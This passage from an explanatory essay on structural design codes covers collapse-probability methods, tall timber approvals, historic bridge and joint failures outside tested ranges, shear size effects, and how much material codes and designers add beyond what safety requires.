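P-695 accepts an average collapse probability of 10 percent within each group of similar archetypes, and up to 20 percent for a single archetype. These probabilities are for the case where the very rare earthquake occurs, so the overall risk of collapse is much lower. A building that passes with evidence rated good can fail if the evidence is only fair, much as the Eurocode requires more material when tests are few.

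Researchers have also applied the procedure to systems that were already in the codes. *Evaluation of the FEMA P-695 Methodology* (Kircher, Deierlein and colleagues, 2010) found that these systems generally provide the intended safety, with certain exceptions. The Applied Technology Council's *FEMA P-2343, Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High-Seismic Regions*, a later study of about 800 archetypes, found that the probability of collapse rises with the strength of shaking at the site, even though buildings are designed to be proportionally stronger. Stronger shaking pushes a building further sideways, but extra strength doesn't let it move further before it falls. Some permitted systems may therefore miss the 10 percent target that a new system has to meet in the most dangerous regions. Their long service record is weak evidence of safety in strong earthquakes.

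### Towers

P-695 does not cover very tall buildings, partly because its earthquake records contain too little slow shaking to test them. The Applied Technology Council's *Erratum* (2010) sets the limit at 4 seconds for one full sway back and forth, or about 20 to 30 storeys for moment frames. It corrects the printed report, which gave 0.4 seconds.

A 60-storey tower in San Francisco with a concrete core and no moment frame falls outside both P-695 and the height table. Engineers get such towers approved under the alternatives clause by performance-based design, in which they show by simulation how the particular building will behave. They usually follow guidelines from the Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center at Berkeley. The engineer first agrees on criteria with the building official and a panel of reviewers, which typically includes a structural engineer and a specialist in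 ground motion. The engineer subjects a computer model of the whole tower to at least 11 earthquake records scaled to the maximum considered earthquake. Only the parts chosen to yield may do so, and the forces on brittle parts must not exceed their strength. The peak sideways movement in any storey, averaged across the records, must not exceed 3 percent of the storey's height.

Unlike P-695, this method does not scale the earthquakes up until the building falls, so it does not directly measure the margin against collapse. It is also much harder to check than the floor beam, and the decision depends heavily on whether the reviewers ask the right questions about the model.

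### Tall timber

Cross-laminated timber went from needing individual approvals to being included in the code's tables within about a decade. Manufacturers make it by gluing layers of boards at right angles into panels stiff enough for the walls and floors of tall buildings. An early example in Line and Amini (2023) is Stadthaus, a nine-storey block of flats in London. In 2009, four labourers and a supervisor put up its timber in nine weeks. American codes then allowed at most six storeys of heavy timber for offices, largely because of the risk of fire.

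In 2017, researchers ran five fire tests at a federal laboratory in Maryland, using furnished apartments in a full-size two-storey timber structure. They covered the timber with gypsum board in one test, left part of it bare in two, and left it bare but used sprinklers in the last two. Even without sprinklers, the structure stood while the furniture burned out. Code officials approved new rules in 2018, and the 2021 International Building Code added three types of timber building to the existing one. The limits below are for buildings with sprinklers.

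| Type | Exposed timber | Offices, storeys | Apartments, storeys | Height, feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV-A | None | 18 | 18 | 270 |
| IV-B | Limited areas | 12 | 12 | 180 |
| IV-C | Most surfaces | 9 | 8 | 85 |
| IV-HT (the older type) | Most surfaces | 6 | 5 | 85 |

These limits concern fire, and timber had to qualify separately for earthquakes. WoodWorks, an American organisation that supports timber construction, notes that new systems for resisting earthquakes need significant research beyond what floors and columns require. *Determination of Seismic Performance Factors For Cross Laminated Timber Shear Wall System*, by van de Lindt, Amini and colleagues, used P-695 to propose two kinds of timber wall for the 2022 edition of ASCE 7. One has an R of 3, and the other has an R of 4 but must be made only of tall, narrow panels. Both are limited to 65 feet, or about six storeys. A developer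 can therefore satisfy the fire rules with an 18-storey timber building in Seattle, but will normally need a concrete core or a steel frame to resist earthquakes.

Even the 65-foot approval applies only to platform construction, in which each storey's walls stand on the floor below. Builders can work faster with walls three or four storeys high and floors hung from their sides. According to *Getting Cross-Laminated Timber into U.S. Design Codes* (van de Lindt, Koliou and Bahmani, 2023), this "balloon" arrangement must go through P-695 separately. Nearly all the connections the researchers tested carried more than twice their design strength, and some carried nearly six times. They still planned about half a million simulations, combining 36 archetypes and 22 earthquake records with a range of R factors and intensities. They were also redesigning the archetypes after negotiations with the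 expert panel and code committees, and aimed for the 2028 edition of ASCE 7.

Developers who want to exceed the new limits can still use the alternatives clause. Milwaukee approved Ascent, a 25-storey building with 19 storeys of timber on a concrete base, after fire tests on its columns. It opened in 2022.

### Fixed rules or stated performance

A prescriptive rule specifies what to build, such as a maximum beam depth, while a performance rule specifies what the building must achieve, such as a collapse probability below 10 percent. Training material from the Montana Department of Labor & Industry (2024) notes that prescriptive codes use fixed values on the assumption that these describe an acceptable risk. The P-2343 results suggest that this assumption can be wrong even for systems in common use. Fixed limits also exclude safe designs along with dangerous ones, as Brunel complained in 1849.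 A performance rule lets a reviewer ask directly whether a building is safe enough, and apply the same standard to timber as to concrete.

Prescriptive rules are easier to check than simulations. Few building departments employ anyone who can judge a collapse simulation, but any official can check that a beam weighs no more than 408 pounds per foot. Fixed limits also leave less room for a designer to adjust a model until it gives the desired answer. Most importantly, a simulation includes only the kinds of failure its modelers put into it. A model of the end-plate joint without the slab would not have shown the bolts breaking, however many earthquakes the researchers simulated.

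A performance assessment is therefore better evidence than an inherited limit if tests cover the form in question well. Otherwise, a 10 percent collapse probability may be little more than the modeller's opinion, and the fixed limit is the safer guide.

P-695 and the prequalified connections combine the two approaches. Specialists assess a whole class of designs once, and the committee turns the result into a few fixed numbers that an ordinary checker can use. An engineer designing a six-storey timber building today needs only an R of 3 and a height limit of 65 feet, and doesn't have to repeat the simulations behind them. The drawback is that new methods must wait for the International Code Council to revise its codes, which it does every three years. Tall timber took four of those cycles to go from Stadthaus to the 2021 code.

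## Failures outside the studied range

The code states the 65-foot limit on timber walls, but many rules state no limit. A strength formula gives an answer for a beam of any depth, even if the tests used to develop it included no beams deeper than two feet. The validated design space is the range of forms, sizes, materials and conditions for which tests and service experience support the checking rules. A designer can go outside that range without breaking a rule or making an arithmetic error.

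The simplest way to leave the studied range is to build something bigger. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, traces this problem back to Galileo, who described large ships and obelisks that broke up even though their builders had carefully copied the proportions of smaller, successful ones (AISC, 2006). Doubling every dimension of an obelisk multiplies its weight by eight but the cross-section that carries the weight by only four, so the stress doubles.

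### Bridges built to accepted practice

In 1977 Paul Sibly, a doctoral student at the University of London, and his supervisor A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. *The 30 year failure cycle*, by the forensic engineer Brady, describes the pattern they found in the most prominent bridge collapses. In early bridges of a given type, some effect had little influence on strength or stability. As the bridges grew larger, the effect became decisive, and designers who followed the accepted method did not check for it.

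| Bridge | Form | How it failed | Departure from earlier bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | A girder buckled sideways | Longest of its type, at nearly 100 feet |
| Tay, 1879 | Iron trusses on tall piers | Wind blew the high girders down | Longest bridge in the world, but with spans of ordinary length |
| Quebec, 1907 | Steel cantilever | Compression members buckled during construction | Main span of 1,800 feet, nearly 100 feet more than the record |
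| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Suspension bridge | The deck oscillated in a 42-mile-an-hour wind | Much lighter and narrower for its span |

The Dee girders, whose collapse led to the 1849 royal commission, had wrought-iron ties that squeezed and bent the cast iron. Engineers had regarded the ties as a reserve of strength. According to Petroski's review of these cases in American Scientist (2004), the government inspector who passed the bridge in 1846 disliked this kind of trussing, but virtually admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working.

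The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fits the pattern best. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the early nineteenth century, and John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures and stiffened his decks with trusses and diagonal stays. His method worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind-driven motion. They left out the stays and, according to the Open University's *Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge failure*, gradually reduced their margins. Tacoma's 2,800-foot main span was 72 times the width of its deck, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington. But the two bridges had similar ratios of span to depth, so a designer who looked only at that figure would have seen a precedent. Investigators concluded that the design met the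 accepted practice of its day. There had already been warnings from other suspension bridges. The Golden Gate Bridge undulated slightly in the wind, and the Thousand Islands Bridge moved enough to endanger it.

The Tay and Quebec bridge collapses are less clear examples of failure outside the studied range. No span of the Tay Bridge was longer than engineers had built before. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, assumed a wind force barely one-fifth of what may have struck it, and the president of the court of inquiry also blamed poor construction and maintenance. At Quebec, a royal commission found the work disorganised, and the chief consulting engineer had never visited the site. Ordinary mistakes contributed a good deal to both collapses, and engineers could have found them using the knowledge of the time.

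### The thirty-year cycle

Sibly and Walker also noticed that the failures came 28 to 33 years apart. Two steel box-girder bridges, at Milford Haven in Wales and Melbourne in Australia, collapsed during construction in 1970, which extended the series to 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970. Sibly and Walker suggested that thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next, but they offered the interval only as a point for discussion.

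If the first and last dates are fixed and the three in between fall at random, the chance that no gap is shorter than 28 years is about 1 in 1,400. That is impressive only if these five were the only collapses available. A researcher choosing the middle three from twenty other collapses could form 1,140 different sets, and could expect about one of them to be this regular by luck. Sibly and Walker had less freedom than that because they chose their cases by cause. But deciding whether a collapse revealed a new kind of behaviour takes judgment, and whoever decides already knows the date, which could influence the choice.

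Petroski's forecast from the early 1990s is a fairer test. He predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically around 2000, as the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported at the time. The deck of such a bridge hangs from straight cables running to a tower. None failed as he predicted, but cables on several of these bridges shook in wind and rain, and engineers fitted dampers.

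Petroski then counted two footbridges instead, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London. Neither collapsed, but both swayed so much when they opened in 1999 and 2000 that the authorities closed them. When an interstate highway bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, he told Discover that the date might still be in range, although he had not yet studied the case. He later excluded it because the cause was undersized connecting plates. According to Brady, Petroski expects the next failure around 2030, again most likely in a cable-stayed bridge. A cycle is very hard to refute if it allows for a change of bridge type, a closure without a collapse and a delay of seven years.

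The footbridges do support the idea behind the cycle. People push slightly sideways as they walk, at half the rate of their footsteps. This had never mattered on short, heavy footbridges, and designers ignored it. The new bridges were long and light enough to sway naturally at about that rate. When the bridges began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. Engineers had tested the Paris bridge with 150 people dancing to a beat and had not found the problem.

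Nobody has counted how many structural forms engineers have built at larger sizes without trouble. Cable-stayed bridges are one example so far. The collapses show that a successful form can have a hidden danger that grows with size, but not how often this happens.

### Welded joints at Northridge

The joints that fractured in the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles were of a type that laboratories and code committees had examined for 25 years. Builders welded the beam's top and bottom flanges directly to the column and bolted its web, the vertical plate between the flanges, to a steel tab. In a strong earthquake, the beam was supposed to yield next to the joint while the welds held. Researchers measured success by plastic rotation, the angle through which the joint bends permanently before it breaks. Designers wanted about 0.015 to 0.02 radians, or roughly one degree.

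Reis and Bonowitz, in *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, published in 2000, went back through the tests.

| Tests published | Number of joints | Beam depth, inches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 24 | 8 | Rotations of 0.046 to 0.069 in the beams, with some weld fractures |
| 1972–73 | 8 | Up to 24 | Rotations of 0.02 to 0.06, but four of the five with bolted webs broke abruptly |
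| 1985 | 8 | 18 | Six broke in a brittle way |
| 1987–88 | 8 of the usual type | 18 and 21 | Only four rotated more than 0.01 |
| 1993 | 8 | 21 and 24 | Only one exceeded 0.015 |

Before the Northridge earthquake, no test programme had used a beam deeper than 24 inches or heavier than 76 pounds per foot. Many of the fractures in the earthquake were in beams 30 and 36 inches deep, weighing up to 300 pounds per foot. In 1985, researchers set out to verify the joints of a 47-storey building in San Francisco that would use 36-inch beams. They tested 18-inch beams and concluded that they had verified the design, even though most of the beams broke.

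Beams in steel frames became larger because labour became expensive. In early frames, nearly every beam had rigid joints to its columns, so each beam could be small. By the 1980s designers had found it cheaper to make only a few joints rigid and use much larger members at those joints. Office computers helped them find the lightest frame that met the code, but the software did not analyse the joints.

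When a deeper beam bends through the same angle, its flanges have to stretch more. Suppose a beam yields over a length of 18 inches and bends through 0.02 radians. The average stretch in a flange is the rotation times half the beam's depth, divided by the yielded length. That is 0.02 × 9/18, or 1 percent, for a beam 18 inches deep, and 2 percent for one 36 inches deep. The yielded length depends mainly on the span, so it does not double with the depth. Thick flanges add to the risk because the surrounding steel keeps the middle of the weld from yielding, which raises the stress there. After the earthquake, two researchers compared 91 test joints and found that deeper beams were less ductile, though the results varied widely.

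In the late 1960s builders also adopted a faster welding process, and the wire they most often used had no guaranteed toughness, the ability to resist a growing crack. Steel mills began to supply beams considerably stronger than the specified grade, so the welds were weaker relative to the steel they joined. As a result, a joint built in 1990 could behave quite differently from one built to the same drawing in 1970.

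Size alone does not explain the failures, because the later tests went badly even within the range that researchers had studied. Researchers usually blamed the fractures on poor workmanship, but Reis and Bonowitz argue that workmanship this poor was normal. Engineers interviewed afterwards for the SAC Joint Venture's *SAC Phase 1 Analytical Studies of Building Performance* admitted that they had been too optimistic about the tests and had tended to forget the bad results. Egor Popov, the leading California researcher, had cautioned in 1969 against extrapolating to other sections. He later said, "My flaw was that I wasn't sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were."

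The 1988 Uniform Building Code strengthened the trend by accepting the welded joint for beams of any size. According to Hamburger, in *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames*, an engineer who preferred another type had to prove that it would work under forces 25 percent higher. The service record that seemed to justify this preference contained very little evidence, because engineers had closely inspected fewer than a dozen such buildings after the earthquakes of 1964, 1971 and 1985 combined. In 1996, engineers looked behind the finishes of a six-storey building near San Francisco that the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake had shaken, and found 107 damaged joints.

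The damage at Northridge was also easy to miss. Hamburger recalls that an engineer inspecting the city hall in Santa Clarita opened a ceiling and a broken bolt fell on his head. Some joints had cracked while the frame was still almost elastic. None of the welded frames collapsed, so the buildings met the code's basic aim of protecting life, and about half of those inspected had no joint damage. But the frames had far less ductility than their designers had counted on, and a longer or stronger earthquake might have used up the ductility they had left.

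### Deep concrete without stirrups

The second case concerns shear, the tendency of one part of a member to slide past another. Near a support, shear can open a diagonal crack through the concrete. Beams usually contain stirrups, loops of steel that cross such cracks and hold them closed. Slabs often have none, so much of the force must pass through the rough faces of the crack, where stones on one side catch against the other. Cracks open wider in a deeper slab, so the faces catch less.

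For decades the American concrete code did not account for the effect of depth on shear strength. It put the shear stress that plain concrete could resist at 2√f, where f is the compressive strength in pounds per square inch. For concrete with a compressive strength of 4,000 pounds per square inch, the formula gives 126 pounds per square inch.

In 1955, part of the roof of an Air Force warehouse at Shelby, Ohio, fell when a beam about 36 inches deep broke in shear where it had no stirrups. The stress was about 70 pounds per square inch, although the code of the time permitted 90. The Portland Cement Association tested model beams 12 inches deep, which carried about twice the stress of the real one. When its engineers also pulled on the models lengthwise, the strength dropped by half. They concluded that the roof had shrunk and cooled while its supports held it in place, which put the beams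 into tension. The explanation was reasonable, but the models were only a third of the real depth, so the tests could not show whether depth affected strength.

Later researchers tested for that effect directly. In Toronto in the 1960s, Gaspar Kani broke beams up to 4 feet deep and found that the stress at failure dropped as depth increased. In the 1980s, Japanese engineers tested beams from 4 inches to nearly 10 feet deep. The deepest failed at about a third of the stress that the shallowest carried.

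The de la Concorde overpass in Laval, near Montreal, opened in 1970, after Kani's tests. At each end, a concrete slab about four feet thick projected 13 feet over the highway to carry the central span. The slab had no stirrups. At a hearing of the Johnson Commission (2007), the public inquiry into the overpass, an expert confirmed that all parties agreed the 1966 Canadian code had required none. The Commission's *Evaluation of Structural Design* repeats the original kind of check. A strip of slab 48 inches wide, with 48 inches from its underside to the main steel, carried a shear force of 133,800 pounds. Dividing the force by the area gives a stress of 58 pounds per square inch, below the 69.6 the code allowed.

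The same engineers then applied the 2006 Canadian bridge code, whose method accounts for depth. They also modelled the overpass in three dimensions because it crossed the highway at an angle, which concentrated force in one corner. The table shows strength divided by required strength, so any value below 1 fails the check.

| Check | With the 2006 design truck | With the 1966 design truck |
|---|---|---|
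| Bending at the corner | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Shear at the corner | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Shear 2 feet further in | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Shear 8 feet further in | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The slab's corner fails in shear even under the old truck, although the newer one is nearly twice as heavy. The slab passes in bending, so its weakness is specific to shear. Its depth explains only part of the shortfall. The skewed layout and the newer load factors also contribute.

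The overpass stood for 36 years because real loads stayed below the factored ones. On 30 September 2006 the corner broke and the span fell, killing five people and injuring six. Johnson, Couture and Nicolet (2007), in *Rapport d’enquête sur l’effondrement d’une partie du viaduc de la Concorde*, found that no single defect could have caused the collapse. Builders had placed some hanger bars below the main top steel instead of level with it, which left a weak plane in the concrete. Water and salt damaged the poor concrete there, and a crack spread for years. UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases* notes that the commission classed the missing shear reinforcement as a contributing cause, not a principal one. Stirrups would have crossed the growing crack, but the collapse is weaker evidence for the size effect than the laboratory tests.

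The commissioners also concluded that neither the standards of the 1970s nor those of 2007 addressed the danger of deteriorating concrete in thick slabs without stirrups. Before they finished, Quebec's transport ministry asked consultants to help inspect 135 similar structures, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Thick concrete slab structures under scrutiny in Quebec* (2007).

The American code finally changed in 2019. The new edition, ACI 318-19, multiplies the shear strength of concrete without stirrups by a size factor,

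λs = √(2/(1 + d/10)), but no more than 1

where d is the depth in inches from the compressed face to the main steel. *Development of One-Way Shear Design Provisions of ACI 318-19 for Reinforced Concrete* gives the full expression. Without any lengthwise force, and with ordinary concrete, the stress is 8 × λs × ρ^(1/3) × √f, where ρ is the main steel's share of the cross-section. With 1.56 percent steel and a depth of 10 inches, this equals the old 2√f. Less steel lowers it, because the cracks open wider.

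| Depth d, inches | Size factor | Strength relative to the old formula, with 0.5% steel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 48 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

The old formula therefore overstated the shear strength of a lightly reinforced slab 100 inches deep by a factor of more than three, compared with the new one. Thickening such a slab from 50 to 100 inches doubles its weight but, with the same percentage of steel, raises its shear strength by only 48 percent.

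For the same concrete and steel, the formula predicts that the 36-inch Ohio beam could carry about two-thirds of the shear stress that a 12-inch model could. The beam broke at about half the stress the models had carried. Depth probably accounts for much of the difference and lengthwise tension for the rest, and the formula includes a term for each.

Designers can still use the old formula if the member contains a minimum amount of stirrups, which keep the cracks narrow.

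### A miscalculation in an unusual bridge

On 15 March 2018 a new footbridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto the road beneath it and killed six people. The bridge was an unusual concrete truss with a single line of diagonals along its centre. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, attributed the collapse to calculation errors rather than to the unusual form. The designers had underestimated the force at a joint between a diagonal and the deck, and had overestimated the joint's strength. The bridge code already had a rule for that kind of joint, and a correct calculation would have shown that the joint was too weak.

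An independent firm reviewed the design but did not check the stages of construction or the joints between truss and deck. Cracks then appeared at a joint and grew far wider than engineers normally accept, yet the road stayed open. *Learning from failure*, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), lists calculation errors, inadequate checks and indifference to warning signs among the factors this collapse shares with a British tunnel collapse and a damaged dam spillway.

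The two kinds of failure differ in whether the design would have passed if everyone had applied the rules of the day correctly. Tacoma Narrows and the Northridge joints would have passed, and the slab at Laval did pass. The Florida bridge and the Minneapolis bridge, with its undersized plates, would not have passed. A second engineer repeating the calculation could have prevented the Florida collapse, but at Tacoma Narrows would only have confirmed the mistake.

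The bridge's form still mattered because, with one line of diagonals, the structure had no other path for the load when the joint gave way. A reviewer used to ordinary girder bridges would also have had less experience of where to look for errors. An unusual form can make a simple error more likely and more deadly, even when the rules are sound.

### How long the codes took to change

The accepted checks at Tacoma, Northridge and Laval, and for the footbridges, each left out an effect that had not mattered in the structures on which engineers had based the checks. Someone had usually seen the effect before. Early suspension bridges had blown down, a crowd of protesters had made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway in 1975, and welded joints had cracked in laboratory tests much as they later did at Northridge. But these warnings stayed in research papers or old accident reports, and code writers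 adopted the formulas without including the limits of the tests behind them.

The steel code changed quickly once buildings had failed. Popov's caution came in 1969, 25 years before the earthquake, but within months of the earthquake an emergency amendment withdrew the standard joint and required tests of any replacement. A $12 million federal research programme followed, with more than 120 full-scale tests. It led in 2000 to new design criteria, from which the present list of prequalified connections grew. Morrison, Schweizer and Hassan report in *Seismic Enhancement of Welded Unreinforced Flange-Bolted Web Steel Moment Connections* that even with tougher weld metal and improved details, the old joint did not become ductile enough for special moment frames.

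Changing the rules for concrete took much longer. The American code adopted a size factor 64 years after the warehouse collapse and at least 13 years after the Canadian bridge code had accounted for depth. Zdeněk Bažant, a professor at Northwestern University, spent 35 of those years pressing the American committee to adopt a size law, according to Northwestern University's *After a 35-Year Push, Bažant’s Size Effect Law Adopted for ACI Design*. He attributes the size effect to the energy that a spreading crack releases, whereas others stress the loss of grip between the crack's faces. Structure magazine (2019) called the change timely because more large buildings now rest on thick slabs.

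The difference probably has more to do with how the failures were distributed than with the quality of the evidence. Northridge exposed the same defect in many buildings on one morning, so engineers could no longer blame a careless welder. Deep slabs failed rarely and far apart, and engineers could point to another cause each time. They blamed shrinkage in Ohio and decayed concrete in Laval, and both explanations were partly right.

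## What the limits cost in buildings and bridges

The spare strength that codes require takes extra material. Keeping designers to tested forms takes time and money, and it prevents some useful buildings from being built. The extra material is easier to measure, because anyone with the drawings can compare a beam's strength with its load.

The safety factors add no steel to the floor beam in the first section, because the limit on sagging, which does not involve them, determines its size. Without the factors, the beam would need a nominal strength of 184 kip-feet instead of 296, but the designer would still choose the W18×50. Where strength determines the size, the factors raise the required strength by 61 percent. A beam that keeps the same proportions then weighs about 37 percent more, because strength grows with the cube of a section's size and weight with the square.

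### How much strength goes unused

Moynihan and Allwood (2014), in *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, measured how close real beams come to the code's limits. They collected designs for 23 steel-framed buildings, mostly schools, offices and housing, from three British engineering firms. For each of 10,130 beams, they divided the demand on the beam by the most the code allows, which gives a utilisation ratio. They calculated this ratio for bending, shear, axial force, two kinds of buckling and sagging, and kept the highest. The W18×50 would have a ratio of 0.93, for sagging.

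Moynihan and Allwood found that the steel beams they studied used an average of 0.40 of their capacity, or 0.54 when weighted by mass. About twice as many beams fell below 0.2 as rose above 0.8. Steel beams come in fixed sizes, each with roughly 85 percent of the capacity of the next size up, so a careful designer could average about 0.9. On that basis, they estimated that designers could remove 36 percent of the beam steel and still meet the codes.

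That estimate is probably too high. It assumes that a beam with half the strength weighs half as much, but a deeper section can be much stronger for little extra weight. The researchers also excluded beams that appeared overloaded because they assumed the designers had later enlarged them. Those enlarged beams would probably have had high ratios.

In *The Lightest Beam Method*, Drewniok, Campbell and Orr used a computer to pick the lightest standard beam for each span and load in real floors. This saved 26.5 percent of the steel under the Eurocodes. Limits on sagging or vibration, rather than strength, determined the size of half the beams it picked. The saving rose to 34.5 percent when they loosened the vibration limit and used the steel's average strength instead of its guaranteed strength. They calculate that saving a third of the steel in a frame would cut a building's whole-life carbon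 emissions over 60 years by about 5 percent.

### Repetition and caution

Moynihan and Allwood blame most of the excess on repetition. An engineer sizes the most heavily loaded beam and copies it across the floor, which saves design time and makes mix-ups on site less likely. In a typical building, the five most common sections made up about three-quarters of the beams. Labour has become the larger expense in Britain, where the ratio of fabrication labour cost to material cost rose from 1 in 1960 to 2.88 in 1990. The 35 beams in one small office had an average utilisation ratio of 0.90, and its engineer said there had been time to design it thoroughly and no late changes.

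Dunant, Drewniok and colleagues (2018), in *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames in real design cases*, dispute this explanation. In 27 British designs they found 36 percent of the steel unused, though some of it was in ties and other members needed for stability. Buildings with a more regular set of sections used their steel no better or worse than others, and fabricators told the researchers that bulk discounts were small. The number of beams dropped sharply above a ratio of 0.8, which the researchers attribute to engineers protecting themselves against later design changes.

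The drop at 0.8 is good evidence of caution, because repetition alone would leave the beam that set the size close to 1.0. The lack of a link between regularity and how fully beams are used is weaker evidence against repetition. The researchers measured regularity mainly from the list of sections used, so a building of identical bays looks the same as a varied building in which the engineer copied one large beam everywhere. Beams in the identical bays would use most of their capacity, while many of the copied beams would use little of theirs, so the two kinds of building could cancel out and hide a link.

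Engineers report both adding spare capacity and grouping similar beams. For *Minimising energy in construction*, Orr, Drewniok and colleagues surveyed 129 practitioners, most of them British structural engineers. Asked to choose the strength of a beam that had to resist 200 kilonewton-metres, with all factors already included, 69 percent chose more than 200. The most common reason for the spare capacity was that the span, load or layout might change before construction. Shown a floor plan with many different beams, the median engineer would have done ten sets of calculations. The usual reason was to group similar beams.

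Clients add a further margin by choosing design loads higher than the code requires. Utilisation ratios do not show this margin because they are calculated from the chosen load. According to Drewniok and colleagues, the floors in the two British surveys had average design loads of 4.5 and 4.3 kilonewtons per square metre, including partitions, when the code required 3.5.

Steel beyond what the code requires does make beams safer, although Moynihan and Allwood call it surplus that does not enhance safety. If strength governs the design of the steel beam in the earlier reliability calculation, and the designer uses only 80 percent of its capacity, β rises from 2.5 to 3.6 and the notional probability of failure falls from 1 in 180 to about 1 in 6,000. Engineers cite low collapse rates in support of their codes, but those rates come partly from buildings with this extra steel. If designers removed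 it everywhere, past experience would be weaker evidence that the safety factors are large enough.

Industry advice now points towards removing over-design. In *Best practice for designing low embodied carbon steel buildings*, Balan, Brown and colleagues tell designers to bring utilisation as close to 1.0 as possible and not to allow for undefined future uses. In *The structural diet*, Ruggiero (2026) still describes over-design as systemic and advises engineers not to add extra safety factors to those in the code.

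### What the code itself adds

The code itself causes some waste, even when a designer follows it exactly. The European research project CoDe-S estimated this waste for several kinds of floor. According to *Codes for Design of Sustainable Structures*, the European Commission's summary of the project on CORDIS, recalibrating the Eurocode load factors would save about 5 percent of the material on average. Designs would still be some 10 to 25 percent away from the optimum that engineers could reach by analysing the costs and risks of each structure separately. Choosing the factors to minimise cost or emissions, instead of to match a reliability target, could bring the gap below 10 percent.

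These percentages have a different basis from those in the steel surveys, so the two cannot be added together. But they suggest that a developer who wants to save material should begin by cutting what designers and clients add voluntarily, since recalibration would save a fifth as much as choosing the lightest beam that already complies.

### Finding the best margin

The optimum in such studies comes from a simple balance, which Köhler (2025), in *Target Reliability II*, sets out for students. If *p* is the amount of material, the expected cost is

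C(p) + Pf(p) × H

where C is the cost of construction, Pf the probability of failure and H the loss if the structure fails. More material raises the first term and lowers the second. The best design is the one at which another dollar of material would reduce the expected loss by exactly a dollar.

This example uses the same steel beam with invented prices. The beam costs $1,000, each extra 10 percent of strength costs $60, and a failure would cost $100,000. The table ignores interest and rounds to the nearest $10.

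| Strength relative to the code minimum | β over 50 years | Construction | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.0 | $940 | $2,040 | $2,980 |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | $1,000 | $550 | $1,550 |
| 1.1 | 3.0 | $1,060 | $140 | $1,200 |
| 1.2 | 3.4 | $1,120 | $30 | $1,150 |
| 1.3 | 3.8 | $1,180 | $10 | $1,190 |
| 1.4 | 4.1 | $1,240 | $0 | $1,240 |

The best beam here is about 1.2 times as strong as the minimum. The notional probabilities of failure are probably too high, and lower ones would reduce the optimum, so this result does not show that the code is too lax. A beam 20 percentage points too strong costs $90 more than the best one, while a beam 20 points too weak costs $400 more, and the penalty grows quickly below that. An engineer who is unsure of the optimum therefore does better to err on the heavy side. The size of the loss has only a modest effect on the optimum. If a failure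 cost $1 million, the best strength would be about 1.35 times the minimum, 14 percent higher.

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international body of reliability specialists, used this kind of calculation on simple example structures. Its *Target Reliability* gives the resulting targets, shown here with the approximate probability of failure in one year.

| Cost of adding safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
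|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1 million) |

A structure's consequence class depends on the combined cost of building it and of its failure, divided by the cost of building it. Silos and masts have a ratio below about 2 and are classed as minor. Offices and apartments fall between 2 and 5, and hospitals, major bridges and high-rise buildings between 5 and 10. Above 10, the committee recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built.

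The most common case is the middle one, at 4.2. Spread evenly over 50 years, the American floor target of 3.0 comes to about a 1 in 37,000 chance of failure a year and the European target of 3.8 to about 1 in 700,000, so the middle case falls roughly between them.

JCSS recommends a lower target where loads or strengths are very uncertain, because raising reliability costs more there. Raising β by one takes 24 percent more strength for the steel beam, but 52 percent more if the load has a coefficient of variation of 0.40. Earthquake loads are often more uncertain than that. This gives an economic argument for a low earthquake target, which the American committee had taken from past practice. Existing buildings also get lower targets, because strengthening a finished structure costs more than adding steel during design. None of these targets accounts for human error.

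The economically optimal level of safety may still leave people in too much danger. *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design* (Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues, 2019) points out that the JCSS targets do not guarantee an acceptable level of life safety. Köhler therefore adds a minimum based on what society is willing to pay to prevent a death. An owner must keep adding safety as long as it saves lives for less than that amount, even if the owner would lose money. Faber adds that extra material also causes emissions, and that the resulting climate change kills people elsewhere. Setting the minimum also requires a value judgment, and *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation* (National Academies Press) acknowledges that no one knows exactly what failure rate the public accepts for buildings.

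### The price of restricted form

The losses from restricting a structure's form are harder to estimate, because the largest may be in buildings that nobody ever designed. The delays are easier to see. They include 12 years for tall timber and six years for full criteria for steel joints after the Northridge earthquake. Even a general revision is slow. *Sustainability potential of safe structures* (Köhler, 2024) dates the European Commission's mandate for the second-generation Eurocodes to 2012, 15 years before the full suite is due.

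The federal programme after Northridge cost $12 million. Even if testing took the whole budget, its full-scale tests cost less than $100,000 each on average. If 1,000 buildings used the results, the programme would have cost $12,000 per building. A developer who wants an unlisted joint in a single building has to cover the whole cost of specimens and reviewers, and the official may still refuse.

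Approving a whole class of buildings is far cheaper per building than approving each project separately, but somebody has to pay for it up front. Once a new system is in the code, competitors can often use it without sharing the cost of the tests. A firm may therefore prefer to seek approval only for its own project or product and leave general approval to public research, as happened with the timber fire tests at a federal laboratory.

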